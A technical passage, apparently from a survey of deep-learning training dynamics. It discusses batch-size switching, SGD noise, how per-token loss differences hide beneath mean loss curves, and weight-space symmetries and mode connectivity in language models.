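With abundant data, larger batches consistently did better after the same number of steps, as the golden path hypothesis predicts. With the small data sets, the runs behaved the same way at first, but then they levelled off and the small-batch runs ended up better.

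These comparisons are by number of steps, which favours large batches because a batch of 512 uses eight times as much data per step as a batch of 64. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-5m results against the number of examples, larger batches did worse. The experiments therefore show that noise has no hidden benefit in a single pass, but they don't show that large batches are more efficient.

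Noise didn't help in an experiment where the model never saw an example twice. Having nothing to memorise wasn't enough to guarantee this result. A little weight decay, which people often use to prevent memorisation, lowered the test loss on CIFAR-5m even in a single pass, and noise could have helped in a similar way.

#### Changing the batch size partway through

Better results with large batches are consistent with both the golden path and a fork at which low noise leads to a better valley. To distinguish them, Vyas and colleagues changed the batch size during training. If the small-batch run had gone into a worse valley, reducing its noise later should not make it match the large-batch run.

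They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 for 2,880 steps, 60 per cent of the run, and then switched to batches of 512 without changing the learning rate. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the same curve as a run that had used batches of 512 throughout, but shifted to the right. The small-batch run had been following the same path more slowly. They found the same pattern when they switched at other points and when they trained on ImageNet.

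The switch also worked in reverse. When the batch size dropped from 512 to 64 after 960 steps, the loss jumped and then followed a shifted copy of the small-batch curve.

The one-weight model predicts the sudden drop, because the excess loss fades within a few multiples of 1/(ηh) steps once the noise falls. It does not predict the shift, because noise in that model does not affect the average path. The run should therefore rejoin the low-noise curve at the same step, as the CIFAR-5m classifier did when its batch size increased.

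The optimizer may explain the difference. The CIFAR-5m model used SGD with momentum, while the other two used Adam or AdamW, which take shorter steps towards the minimum when gradients are noisy. Where noise dominates, increasing the batch size from 64 to 512 would lengthen those steps by a factor of up to √8, or about 2.8. A noisy Adam run would therefore progress more slowly as well as fluctuate. Vyas and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the three models also differ in other ways.

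#### Comparing the functions

Vyas and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between the models' predictions on test data. As a baseline, they used the distance between two low-noise models that differed only in their random seed, since even these disagree to some extent.

The C4 experiment switched from batches of 64 to 512 and averaged the distances over three pairs of seeds and 32,000 text samples. The CIFAR-5m experiment switched from batches of 32 to 512 after 1,500 of 12,000 steps. In both cases, the distance between the switched model and a low-noise model with the same loss soon fell to almost exactly the baseline. The CIFAR-5m result also held when all runs started from the same weights.

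A model that kept its small batches differed from a low-noise model by more than the baseline difference between two seeds, even when both had the same loss. Noise therefore changes the function while it lasts. A noisy model can travel further along the path than a quieter one and have the same average loss, yet give noticeably different predictions. Their predictions become about as similar as those of two seeds only after the noise falls.

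The experiment shows only that the switched model differed from a low-noise model no more than a model trained with another seed would, and two seeds can still produce models that disagree on many individual inputs. An average distance could also hide a large difference on a rare kind of text. The hypothesis doesn't extend to the weights, at least in its simple form, partly because two networks can have the same neurons in a different order.

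#### Later tests

The batch-switching result has held up at larger scale. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) reports it for problems ranging from linear regression to language-model pretraining, across several architectures, model sizes and data set sizes. After each increase in batch size, the loss quickly joined the curve of a run that had used the larger batch from the start. The paper describes no lasting lag, so the match is closer than for GPT-2-small, whose curves were shifted. It recommends using small batches for most of a run and switching to large ones late, which saves data without changing the final loss or the number of steps.

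*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports a training run of OLMo 1B, a language model with about 1 billion weights, in which the batch size grew during training. The run ended pretraining with a loss of 2.589 nats, slightly below the losses of two other runs, one that used small batches throughout and one that used large batches. It also took 43 per cent fewer steps than the small-batch run. If early noise had sent the model into a worse valley, the run with large batches from the start should have ended with the lower loss.

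Both of these tests concern the loss. There is less evidence about the functions that models learn, since Vyas and colleagues compared predictions on only two models, the larger with 124 million weights. Their experiments also did not include Muon. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) argues that small-batch noise restores Muon's bias towards simple solutions. If that applies in single-pass training, the noise level would affect what kind of model Muon finds, and the golden path hypothesis would need an exception.

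### Where the averaging fails

#### Many passes over the data

In a single pass, the batch gradients average out to the gradient over all the text the model might see. Once the data repeat, they average out to the gradient over the training set. The difference between these two gradients acts like the constant bias b. It stays the same from one epoch to the next, so further training doesn't cancel it, and the model settles at the minimum for the training set. As a result, the loss on unseen data is higher than it would be without the bias, even though the training loss keeps falling.

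Training on the same data repeatedly does not by itself make the noise level important. In *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022) studied least-squares regression with many passes over the same data. They proved that SGD stays centred on the path of noiseless training and that its noise can only raise the expected loss on unseen data. If noiseless training overfits, SGD overfits too. When the learning rate falls to zero slowly enough, the extra loss from noise disappears. They emphasise that noise might still help where the loss has more than one valley.

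In the many-pass experiments of Vyas and colleagues, small batches led to better models on all three small data sets, which fits that possibility. Diagonal linear networks are a simpler case. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues cite earlier work in which SGD found better solutions than noiseless training, and large learning rates helped SGD but harmed gradient descent. A network trained for many epochs can therefore have a predictable loss curve at each noise level and still end up as a different model when the noise level changes.

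#### Unstable learning rates

In the one-weight model, errors shrink only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which requires ηh to be below 2. Above that limit, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the weight diverges even without noise. Just below it, noise adds much more to the loss. At ηh = 1.9, the excess loss is 5ησ², twenty times the usual ησ²/4.

With many weights, SGD can fail at learning rates that work for noiseless gradient descent. For gradient descent, the learning rate times the largest curvature must be below 2. For SGD with a batch size of one, in the least-squares problems of *SGD in the Large*, the learning rate times the sum of all the curvatures must be below 2. If 1,000 directions each have a curvature of 1, the learning rate must be below 2 for gradient descent and below 0.002 for SGD.

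The stricter limit arises because a higher loss makes the gradients noisier, and noisier gradients raise the loss. This feedback dies out if each unit of loss generates less than one unit of further loss in total, and the run diverges if it generates more. Larger batches reduce the noise and so raise the limit, at first in proportion to the batch size.

This kind of threshold helps explain why, in Wen and colleagues' AdamW runs, doubling the learning rate once barely changed the loss, but doubling it again made training fail. AdamW's stability limit differs from SGD's, but its updates must also correct errors faster than they create them.

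#### Biased and very large errors

The results of Vyas and of the Paquette groups all concern noise that averages to zero, so they do not apply to an error that keeps pushing the weights in one direction. The b²/(2h) calculation suggests that such an error could matter even when it is small compared with the batch noise.

Random errors can also do damage if they are rare but huge. Suppose an error 1,000 times the size of the batch noise occurs once in a million steps, with a random sign. Averaged over the run, it only doubles σ². But in the example with h = 1, η = 0.1 and σ = 1, the error would move the weight by 100 and raise the loss by about 5,000 in a single step. With a bowl-shaped loss, the weight would return within about a hundred steps. A neural network's loss has other valleys, and after such a jump the weights might not return to the one they came from.

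## How averaging over tokens hides differences between models

Each point on a loss curve is the average loss over all the tokens in a batch, often hundreds of thousands. Two runs can therefore have almost the same curve even if their models differ slightly on most tokens or greatly on a few.

### Why overlaid curves share their bumps

The finding of Zhang and colleagues that the batch matters about fifty times as much as the update rests on a simple piece of algebra. If Dₜ is batch t, the training loss at that step is L(θₜ₋₁, Dₜ). By the next step it has changed by

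L(θₜ, Dₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ₋₁, Dₜ) = αₜ + βₜ

where

αₜ = L(θₜ, Dₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ₋₁, Dₜ₊₁)

βₜ = L(θₜ₋₁, Dₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

αₜ measures how much the update changes the loss on the same batch, and βₜ measures how much harder or easier the next batch is for the same weights. Each batch held about 524,000 tokens, but the average loss still differs far more from one batch to the next than a single update changes it.

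The curve still falls in the long run, because the updates mostly lower the loss while the differences between batches cancel out. A hard batch raises the curve at one step, and an ordinary batch lowers it again at the next. Between steps 3,000 and 4,000, the validation loss of the Adam model fell by 0.066 nats, from 3.654 to 3.588. That is an average of about 0.00007 nats per step, which is too small to see between neighbouring points.

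Two runs with identical settings but differently shuffled data would have different bumps in their loss curves. The distance between two curves is more informative than their bumps. When both runs see the same batches in the same order, subtracting one curve from the other removes most of the variation caused by the batches. This is the idea behind paired comparison.

### Nearly the same gap on every text

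Bumps line up only if both models have higher losses on the same batches. Zhang and colleagues studied this agreement on held-out text and named it relative generalization invariance. It holds exactly between two models, with weights θ and θ′, if every pair of held-out tokens d and d′ satisfies

L(θ, d) − L(θ, d′) = L(θ′, d) − L(θ′, d′)

Rearranging the equation shows that the gap between the models' losses, L(θ, d) − L(θ′, d), must be the same for every token. The gap differs between tokens for the two invented models in the Marie Curie example, where model A's loss is 2.08 nats lower than model B's on "Warsaw" and 2.08 nats higher on "1867".

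To measure how nearly the rule holds for real models, Zhang and colleagues divided about 21 million held-out tokens into 20,480 subsets of 1,024 tokens each. They averaged each model's loss over each subset and subtracted the model's overall mean. If a and b are the resulting values for two models, their concordance is

r = 2 Cov(a, b) / (Var(a) + Var(b))

A concordance of 1 means the gap is the same on every subset. If every value of b were twice the matching value of a, ordinary correlation would also be 1, but the concordance would be only 0.8, because the gap would depend on how hard the text was.

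In the main experiments, the researchers trained models of 124 million weights with six optimizers: Adam, Adam-mini, Lion, Muon, Soap and Scion. After 2,000 steps, the concordance between the Adam model and each of the others was above 0.95, even in the worst of ten seeds. With other learning rates, the concordance still passed 0.95, but at a different point in training. It was also high late in training when the models had independent starting weights or when the network's design was moderately changed. At 0.7 and 4.5 billion weights, the researchers compared only Adam and Muon and found the same pattern.

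The gap of about 0.07 nats between the Adam and Muon models at step 10,000 comes from a line fitted to the subset losses. Its exact size is less certain than its evenness across subsets, since two tables in the same paper imply average gaps of 0.048 and 0.040 nats at that step. The gap was larger earlier in training, at 0.275 nats at step 1,000 and 0.138 at step 2,000.

The pattern did not hold when the training data changed. The baseline model was trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Models trained on academic papers or computer code never reached a concordance of 0.95 with it, even when both used Adam. With C4, which is also web text, the concordance fell, recovered to a fairly high value and fell again. A large difference in model width had a similar effect. A model that represents each token with 768 numbers agreed with one that uses 384, but not with one that uses 64.

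Those experiments changed the source of the text, which is a bigger change than reshuffling it. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) trained five models of 124 million weights on the same text, each with different starting weights and a different shuffle. They measured each model's loss on each of a million held-out tokens. After step 1,000, the correlation between any two models' losses was above 0.95, so the order of the text seems to matter much less than its source.

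Zhang and colleagues argue that this agreement does not arise because some text is inherently harder to predict. In a further experiment, they trained a model on one held-out token at a time and got its loss down to about 0.001 nats, compared with about 3.5 nats for the normally trained models. They conclude that the difficulty of the tokens themselves accounts for at most about 0.4 per cent of the loss.

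This test seems too easy to pass. If a web page reports that a coin landed heads, a model can memorise the page and predict "heads" with near certainty. But a model that has never seen the page will have an average loss of at least 0.69 nats on such reports. Good models trained on similar text could therefore have high loss on mostly the same tokens, even though each token is easy to memorise. This would also fit the failures, because a model trained on code, or one too narrow to learn much, lacks knowledge that the others have. The same paper proves that the gap is exactly constant in a simple model although the weights differ, but this doesn't establish why real language models behave this way.

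### From subsets to single tokens

Agreement between averages over 1,024 tokens is weaker evidence than agreement on each token. When two models' losses have the same variance, the concordance can be written as

r = 1 − Var(gap) / (2 Var(loss))

Suppose that losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats across single tokens and 0.5 nats across the averages of 1,024-token subsets. Suppose also that the gap between two models varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of 1 nat. These figures are invented but plausible. Averaging over 1,024 tokens divides the gap's standard deviation by 32, to about 0.03 nats. The concordance between the two models is therefore 0.998 on subset averages, compared with 0.94 on single tokens.

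A concordance of 0.94 can still hide large differences on individual tokens. If the variation is Gaussian, the gap between the models' losses is more than 1 nat away from its average on about a third of the tokens. On those tokens, the ratio of the two models' probabilities differs by a factor of more than 2.7 from what a constant gap would give. The concordance stays high because loss varies much more between easy and hard tokens than between the two models.

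Zhang and colleagues repeated their measurement on 5 million single tokens and again found high agreement, so the agreement can't come only from averaging. Differences of the size just described are still possible.

The gap cannot be exactly the same for every token. If the Adam model gives a token a probability of 0.98, its loss on that token is 0.02 nats, and no other model's loss can be 0.07 nats lower, because losses are never negative. So if the average gap is 0.07 nats, the gap must be smaller than that on the easiest tokens and larger on some of the others.

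### Large changes on rare tokens

If the loss rises by d nats on a fraction f of the tokens and stays the same on the rest, the mean rises by

ΔL = f × d

A rise of 1 nat divides the probability of the correct token by 2.7, and a rise of 5 nats divides it by about 150.

| Share of tokens affected | Mean rises by, if d = 1 nat | Mean rises by, if d = 5 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
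| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

In Wen and colleagues' comparison, models trained with the ten well-tuned optimizers had losses within 0.016 nats of each other. A model could lose nearly all its knowledge of a subject that makes up one token in a thousand, and its mean loss would rise by less than a third of that range. If the probability of every other correct token rose by just over 0.5 per cent, it would cancel that increase.

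A larger validation set would measure the mean loss more precisely, but it would not show which tokens' losses had changed. Measuring the loss on only the affected subject would easily show the change, even with a thousand tokens, but it is hard to know which subject to check.

#### Removing one subject from the training data

This arithmetic matters in practice only if a model can lose one area of knowledge without losing much else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, using a classifier to find the medical content. In some runs they removed whole documents. In others they kept the documents but did not train the model to predict the medical tokens, which they either left visible or replaced with a placeholder.

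The filtered models with 1.8 billion weights scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects. It also made the models' written answers to common health questions far less accurate, but caused no major decline in their answers to general instructions.

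On medical text, the largest model trained with placeholders had a loss as high as that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to reducing the computation by a factor of about 30. Apparently a model can learn a good deal of medicine from stray passages in documents mostly about other subjects.

Medicine is not rare in educational text, so the average loss on an unfiltered validation set might well have revealed its removal. But the training loss in the token-filtered runs excluded the medical tokens, so it could not show how badly the model predicted them. The loss on a validation set filtered the same way would exclude them too. An engineer who tightens a data filter and accidentally removes a whole subject could therefore miss the change when checking the result on similarly filtered text.

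#### Rare words and random seeds

Models can also diverge on rare words when the training data stay the same. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied language models of 14 to 410 million weights, with five seeds at each size. They compared the models' full predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q)

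where the sum runs over every possible next token, and p and q are the probabilities the two models give it. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. Otherwise it is the extra loss that the second model would have, compared with the first, on text generated by the first.

The loss fell steadily throughout training, but the distance between models trained from different seeds rose and fell. Until about step 16, all the models gave almost equal probability to every token. By step 256 they had learned how common each token is, and their predictions had become much more alike. They then grew apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context in different ways. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest models mostly stopped converging and ended about as far apart as they had started.

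The models differed more on rare tokens at the end of training than at the start. They also varied more between seeds on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words such as "the" and "of". The sample had only 4,662 tokens from the Pile, so the figures for the rarest words rest on few examples. But Chang and colleagues, using a million tokens, also found that losses on rare tokens varied more between runs. Models therefore tend to differ most on the tokens that have the least influence on the mean.

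These results are compatible with the correlation of more than 0.95 between Chang and colleagues' runs, because that correlation uses only the probability of the correct token, while the divergence covers every possible token. The correlation also ignores differences in scale. As Fehlauer and colleagues point out, two models that predict from word frequencies alone would have almost perfectly correlated losses even if one spread its probabilities much more evenly than the other.

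### Gains and losses that cancel

Most of the examples so far involve a few tokens, but changes across the whole vocabulary can also leave the mean nearly unchanged if the gains roughly equal the losses. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measured how much gains and losses offset each other within a single run. They trained models of 14 to 472 million weights and compared each token's loss at step t with its loss at step 2t.

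Let M be the average size of the change in a token's loss, ignoring its sign, and let D be the share of the total change that cancels. The change in the mean loss is then

|ΔL| = M(1 − D)

Early in training, the loss falls quickly, and then its decline slows rather abruptly. During this slowdown, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5 nats, while D rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The change in the mean loss therefore shrank from 0.375 to 0.025 nats, a factor of 15. Smaller changes on individual tokens account for a factor of 1.5, and increased cancellation between tokens accounts for the remaining factor of 10.

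With M at 0.5 and D at 0.95, the tokens that improved lowered the mean loss by 0.2625 nats, and the tokens that got worse raised it by 0.2375. The two checkpoints therefore differ by 0.025 nats in mean loss, which would be hard to see on most plots, even though the loss on a typical token changed by about twenty times as much.

Mircea and colleagues attribute the cancellation to gradients from different tokens, which mostly point in opposite directions after the slowdown, so an update that lowers the loss on some tokens raises it on others. This happens less in larger models, perhaps because they have more directions in which the loss on many tokens can fall together. Some of the movement in token losses could also be update noise that would fade at a lower learning rate. Comparing checkpoints far apart reduces the effect of brief fluctuations but may not remove it.

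This much cancellation is compatible with the high concordance in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. If the changes were Gaussian, with an average size of 0.5 nats, their standard deviation would be about 0.63 nats. If single-token losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats, as assumed earlier, the concordance between the two checkpoints would still be about 0.98. Two models can therefore have high losses on mostly the same tokens and still assign noticeably different probabilities to a large share of tokens.

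Mircea and colleagues compared stages of one run, so their figures don't measure how much differences in per-token loss cancel between two runs with, say, different optimizers. They do show that the size of a change in mean loss is a poor guide to how much the model's predictions have changed.

### Abrupt learning under a smooth curve

Chang and colleagues saved 222 checkpoints from each training run and found that the loss on a given token often dropped or jumped suddenly, even as the average over the corpus fell smoothly. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't show that a model improves gradually at everything.

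Chang and colleagues picked out 269 tokens whose loss rose a lot during training but was low at the end. For 92 per cent of them, the loss suddenly jumped by more than 1.7 nats before recovering, so the probability of the correct token fell to less than a fifth of its earlier value. A jump like this doesn't always mean that the model got worse, because a better model might give the next word a lower probability if that word was an unlikely choice.

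The mean loss hides sudden changes when they happen at different times. Suppose a model acquires 1,000 abilities, each of which lowers the loss by 2 nats on a separate 0.1 per cent of the tokens. Each ability lowers the mean by 0.002 nats, which is too little to notice. If the model acquires them one by one over the whole run, the loss curve falls smoothly by 2 nats. If it acquired 100 of them at once, the curve would suddenly drop by 0.2 nats.

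*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes what may be a real case of this contrast in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. The ordinary version abruptly became better at using word sequences of every length at about the same time. In a version trained to suppress one of its internal structures, the improvements came one after another, starting with the longest sequences, and the validation loss fell gradually. But the ordinary version's checkpoints were further apart at that stage, which could have made separate improvements look simultaneous.

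In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for hidden changes without deciding in advance which abilities to test. At a series of checkpoints, they found the directions in weight space along which the loss curved most sharply. For each token, they used the gradient and curvature to estimate how much of the change in its loss came from movement along each direction. They then grouped tokens whose loss along the same direction had changed similarly over time.

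The first test of this method used a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer, because the model learned some positions before others. It did not isolate the skill of carrying a one, since only about 51 per cent of the tokens in even the best group involved a carry. Splitting the loss by direction raised that share to 97 per cent. About a third of the groups found this way also had an abrupt change after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off. Grouping by ordinary loss revealed no such changes.

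In a model of 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, the same method found groups with a recognisable grammatical role, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along one direction, for example, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar phrases that do something else, such as continue a list. This resembles the cancellation that Mircea and colleagues measured, but here a reader can identify the two kinds of phrase.

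These results are weaker evidence of sudden learning than the jumps on single tokens. In many groups, the ordinary loss stayed smooth, and only the part due to one direction changed abruptly. Movement along other directions may have smoothed the change out, in which case the model's predictions improved gradually. Kangaslahti and colleagues also studied only three-layer models, partly because the method requires frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute.

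If models do learn many abilities suddenly, two training procedures could produce the same smooth loss curve while their models learn those abilities in a different order. Models taken from the middle of the two runs would then have the same loss but different abilities. A new seed or shuffle seems unlikely to change the order much. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a token's learning curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than 99.93 per cent of other tokens' curves were. But all five runs used the same training recipe, so the experiment did not test whether a new optimizer or number format would change the order.

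## Why many different sets of weights have the same loss

Two training runs with equal loss usually end with very different weights. Some of this difference may have no effect on behavior, because different weights can compute exactly the same function. But the training data don't determine a network's output for every possible input, so two networks can fit the data equally well and still behave differently on other inputs.

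### Different weights, same function

A network that multiplies its input x by one weight, a, and the result by another, b, outputs abx, so a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same output for every input. Both pairs lie on the continuous curve ab = 1, and training could move the weights along it without changing the network's function.

Reordering a layer's hidden units also leaves the network's outputs unchanged, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. The reordered copies are separate points in weight space. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with 2,048 hidden units in each feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately. The units in one such layer can be ordered in about 10^5,894 ways.

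Transformers allow further changes. An attention head, which moves information between tokens, compares tokens using two matrices, W_Q and W_K, but only the product W_Q W_Kᵀ affects the comparison. We can therefore multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix M and W_K by the transpose of M's inverse without changing the function. The same is true of the two matrices that determine what information the head passes on. We can also rotate the signals that pass between layers if we rotate every layer's weights to match.

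The language models had 48 heads with 64 dimensions each, so M has 4,096 entries. Two such matrices per head allow about 393,000 independent small changes to the weights that don't change the model's function. Rotations add about 131,000 more. But a model of this design has at least 45 million weights, so these symmetries cover only about 1 per cent of the directions in weight space.

### Different functions, same loss

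Suppose a classifier has to distinguish squares from circles, and in its training data every square is red and every circle is blue. Let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The model computes the score us + vc, where u and v are its weights, and gives "square" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Since s = c in every training image, the loss depends only on u + v.

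| u | v | Training loss (nats) | Probability of "square" for a red circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.049 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.95 |

More validation images from the same source would not separate these models, because they give identical answers on all of them. Further training wouldn't help either. The gradients for u and v are equal on every image, so SGD changes both weights by the same amount and u − v keeps its starting value. The random starting weights therefore decide what the model does with a red circle. (Weight decay would slowly shrink the difference between u and v.)

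### Flat directions

In both examples the weights can move in some direction without changing the loss. To look for such flat directions in a larger network, researchers use the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its eigenvectors are a set of perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. If we move distances d₁, d₂, … from a minimum along these directions, the loss rises by about

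½(h₁d₁² + h₂d₂² + …)

For the network abx with loss (ab − 1)²/2, the two curvatures at a minimum are a² + b² and 0. The curvature is zero along the curve ab = 1, where the function stays the same. The classifier's loss also has zero curvature in the direction that raises u and lowers v by the same amount, but moving in that direction changes the function on inputs that the data lack. So we can't tell from a zero curvature whether the function changes on those inputs.

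The other eigenvalue is also hard to interpret. It is 2 when a = b = 1 and 100.01 when a = 10 and b = 0.1, although both pairs of weights give the same function. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 would be stable at the first pair and unstable at the second.

#### Measured curvatures

*Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (2024) measured the curvatures of three image classifiers with 20,000 to 300,000 weights. It reports that usually most eigenvalues are near zero and a small fraction are much larger. For deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units, *Depth, Not Data* (2026) derives a formula for the number of zero eigenvalues in the part of the Hessian that remains when the model fits its data. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and weight matrices of rank 10, the formula gives (100 − 10)² = 8,100 zero eigenvalues and 1,900 nonzero ones.

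The symmetries of the weights may explain little of this, given the estimate of 1 per cent. Arjevani (2026) proposes in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* that a trained network lies near a more symmetric reference network, which we can reach by changing, for instance, the design or the data. The reference network's Hessian has symmetries beyond those of the weights, and these force many of its eigenvalues to be zero or equal to one another. The trained network has these symmetries only approximately, so those eigenvalues spread out into clusters.

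A model with 100 billion weights has a Hessian with 10²² entries, far too many to store. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, instead compute the product of the Hessian H with a chosen direction v. They move the weights slightly both ways along v and compare the gradients:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

By repeating this, they estimated the distribution of curvatures in open language models with up to 100 billion weights. *HessFormer* (2025), which describes an earlier version of this approach, interprets clusters of near-zero eigenvalues as flat directions. But these measurements cannot show that a direction is exactly flat. Granziol and Juarev estimate that the typical error in Hv is about 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in BF16, so a curvature of one millionth would look the same as zero.

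Training experiments also show signs of redundancy. In *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, Singh, He and colleagues (2024) trained whole networks for a while, then updated only the scale factors in the normalisation layers. The results matched those of training all the weights throughout. Most weights apparently didn't need to change after that initial period, at least in the image classifiers tested.

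#### Moving further at a lower cost

Update noise moves the weights much further in flat directions than in steep ones. Suppose a network has two directions, one with curvature 1 and one with curvature one millionth. The weights start at the minimum in both directions, and SGD runs for a million steps with η = 0.01 and σ = 1.

| Curvature | Typical distance from the minimum | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
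| 1 | 0.07 | 0.0025 |
| 0.000001 | 10 | 0.00005 |

In the steep direction, the pull towards the minimum balances the noise within a few hundred steps, so the noise formula for the one-weight model gives both the typical distance from the minimum and the extra loss. In the flat direction, the pull is so weak that it would shrink a displacement made at the start by only 1 per cent over the whole run. The random steps therefore add up to a typical distance of ησ√t = 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, where t is the number of steps. The extra loss is half the curvature times the squared distance, or 0.00005 nats. The weight moves about 140 times as far as in the steep direction but adds only a fiftieth as much to the loss.

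This advantage is temporary. After a few hundred million steps, the weight in the flat direction would settle at a typical distance of about 71, and the extra loss would be 0.0025 nats, the same as in the steep direction.

The example also assumes equally strong noise in both directions, but SGD has no noise along the curve ab = 1. Each batch's loss is the same everywhere on the curve, so its gradient has no component along it. Adam can still move the weights along the curve. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, the gradient for b is 100 times as large as the gradient for a, so SGD changes almost only b. Adam rescales the gradients so that both weights take steps of similar size, and much of that movement is along the curve. Two optimizers can therefore reach weights that differ in a direction that doesn't affect the loss.

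### Regions that look flat to the optimizer

A direction can be effectively flat for a training run even if the loss changes along it. Suppose the weight in the flat direction starts 100 away from its minimum. The loss is then 0.005 nats higher than at the minimum, a difference that a large enough validation set could detect. But in a million steps the gradient moves the weight back by only about 1, while the noise moves it by about 10 in either direction, so SGD cannot reliably move the weight toward its minimum.

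By this argument, a run starts to behave as if it had reached a flat region once the remaining differences in loss are too small to distinguish from noise. This can happen even if no direction is exactly flat and the run is not near a true minimum. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies exact redundancies among weights, usually assumes unlimited data and a model at its best possible loss. Large language models stop training well short of that, so flatness due to noise may describe them better, although nobody has proved this for real networks.

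The size of the region depends on the training procedure. In the example, a batch 100 times as large would reduce the random movement from 10 to 1, which is about the size of the gradient's pull. Unlike the points on the curve ab = 1, the points in such a region can correspond to different functions.

### Aligning two networks

If two trained networks differed only by a symmetry, undoing it would give them the same weights. The simplest test is to blend their weights, as Konda did. Take a network with two ReLU units that outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is |x|. Its incoming weights are 1 and −1. A copy with the units in reverse order has incoming weights −1 and 1, so averaging the two copies gives 0 and 0, and the averaged network outputs zero for every input. If we first reorder one copy's units to match the other's, the average still computes |x|.

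Theus and colleagues apply the same test to trained transformers. For models with weights θ_A and θ_B, the loss barrier is the largest value of

L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)]

for λ between 0 and 1. A barrier of zero means that no blend has a higher loss than the corresponding average of the two original losses. They measured barriers between separately trained image classifiers on two collections of small photographs, and between two language models trained on books. Each alignment method changed the weights without changing either model's function.

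| Alignment | Images, 10 classes | Images, 100 classes | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Match units with similar outputs | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Match similar weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learn an alignment by reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learn an alignment with rotations too | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Most of the apparent separation between these models therefore came from symmetries. The worst blend of the language models gave the correct token a lower probability than the originals did, by a geometric average factor of about 77 without alignment and 1.5 after the best alignment.

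But a low barrier does not show that two models compute the same function. The method aligned the models by lowering the loss of their blend, without comparing the original models' answers. The classifiers that rely on shape and colour have no barrier between them, because every blend of (3, 0) and (0, 3) has u + v = 3 and therefore the same loss, yet they disagree about red circles.

Width can also produce low barriers. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes a finding that models tend to blend well without alignment as they get wider. The proposed explanation is that neither model uses the directions the other relies on, so the blend behaves like an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions we combine. Two quite different models could then share one set of weights without interfering with each other.

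### Paths of low loss

A curved path of nearly constant loss can also connect two solutions when the loss rises along the straight line between them. Vlaar and Frankle (2021) recount in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* that two groups found such paths in 2018 between image classifiers trained from different random weights. Solutions had therefore seemed to lie in separate valleys partly because researchers had looked only along straight lines.

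Some sets of solutions are disconnected. For abx, the curve ab = 1 has one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative, and any path between them must cross ab = 0. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) shows that the minima of a two-layer linear network with invertible square weight matrices also form two separate pieces. But if the network has at least two hidden units, swapping two of them moves a solution from one piece to the other, so all the minima are connected if we allow reordering of hidden units.

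An optimizer may tend to reach one part of a connected set of low-loss weights. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the singular values of weight matrices in GPT-2 models trained with AdamW and Muon. AdamW's matrices had a few outliers, while Muon's values were more concentrated. The loss rose substantially along straight lines between models, even when both were trained with the same optimizer, but curved paths of low loss connected every pairing. Along these paths, the singular values kept their typical pattern when both models came from the same optimizer, and changed smoothly from one pattern to the other when one model came from AdamW and the other from Muon.

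Weight decay may explain part of the difference. If an AdamW run with weight decay λ converges, every entry of its weight matrices is at most 1/λ in absolute value. Muon instead limits each matrix's largest singular value to 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, both limits are 10. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of ones meets AdamW's limit, but its largest singular value is 1,000, a hundred times Muon's limit. Pretraining runs usually stop before they converge, so these limits need not hold exactly. Zhang and colleagues' models also ended far apart when trained with different optimizers, although their main experiments used no weight decay.

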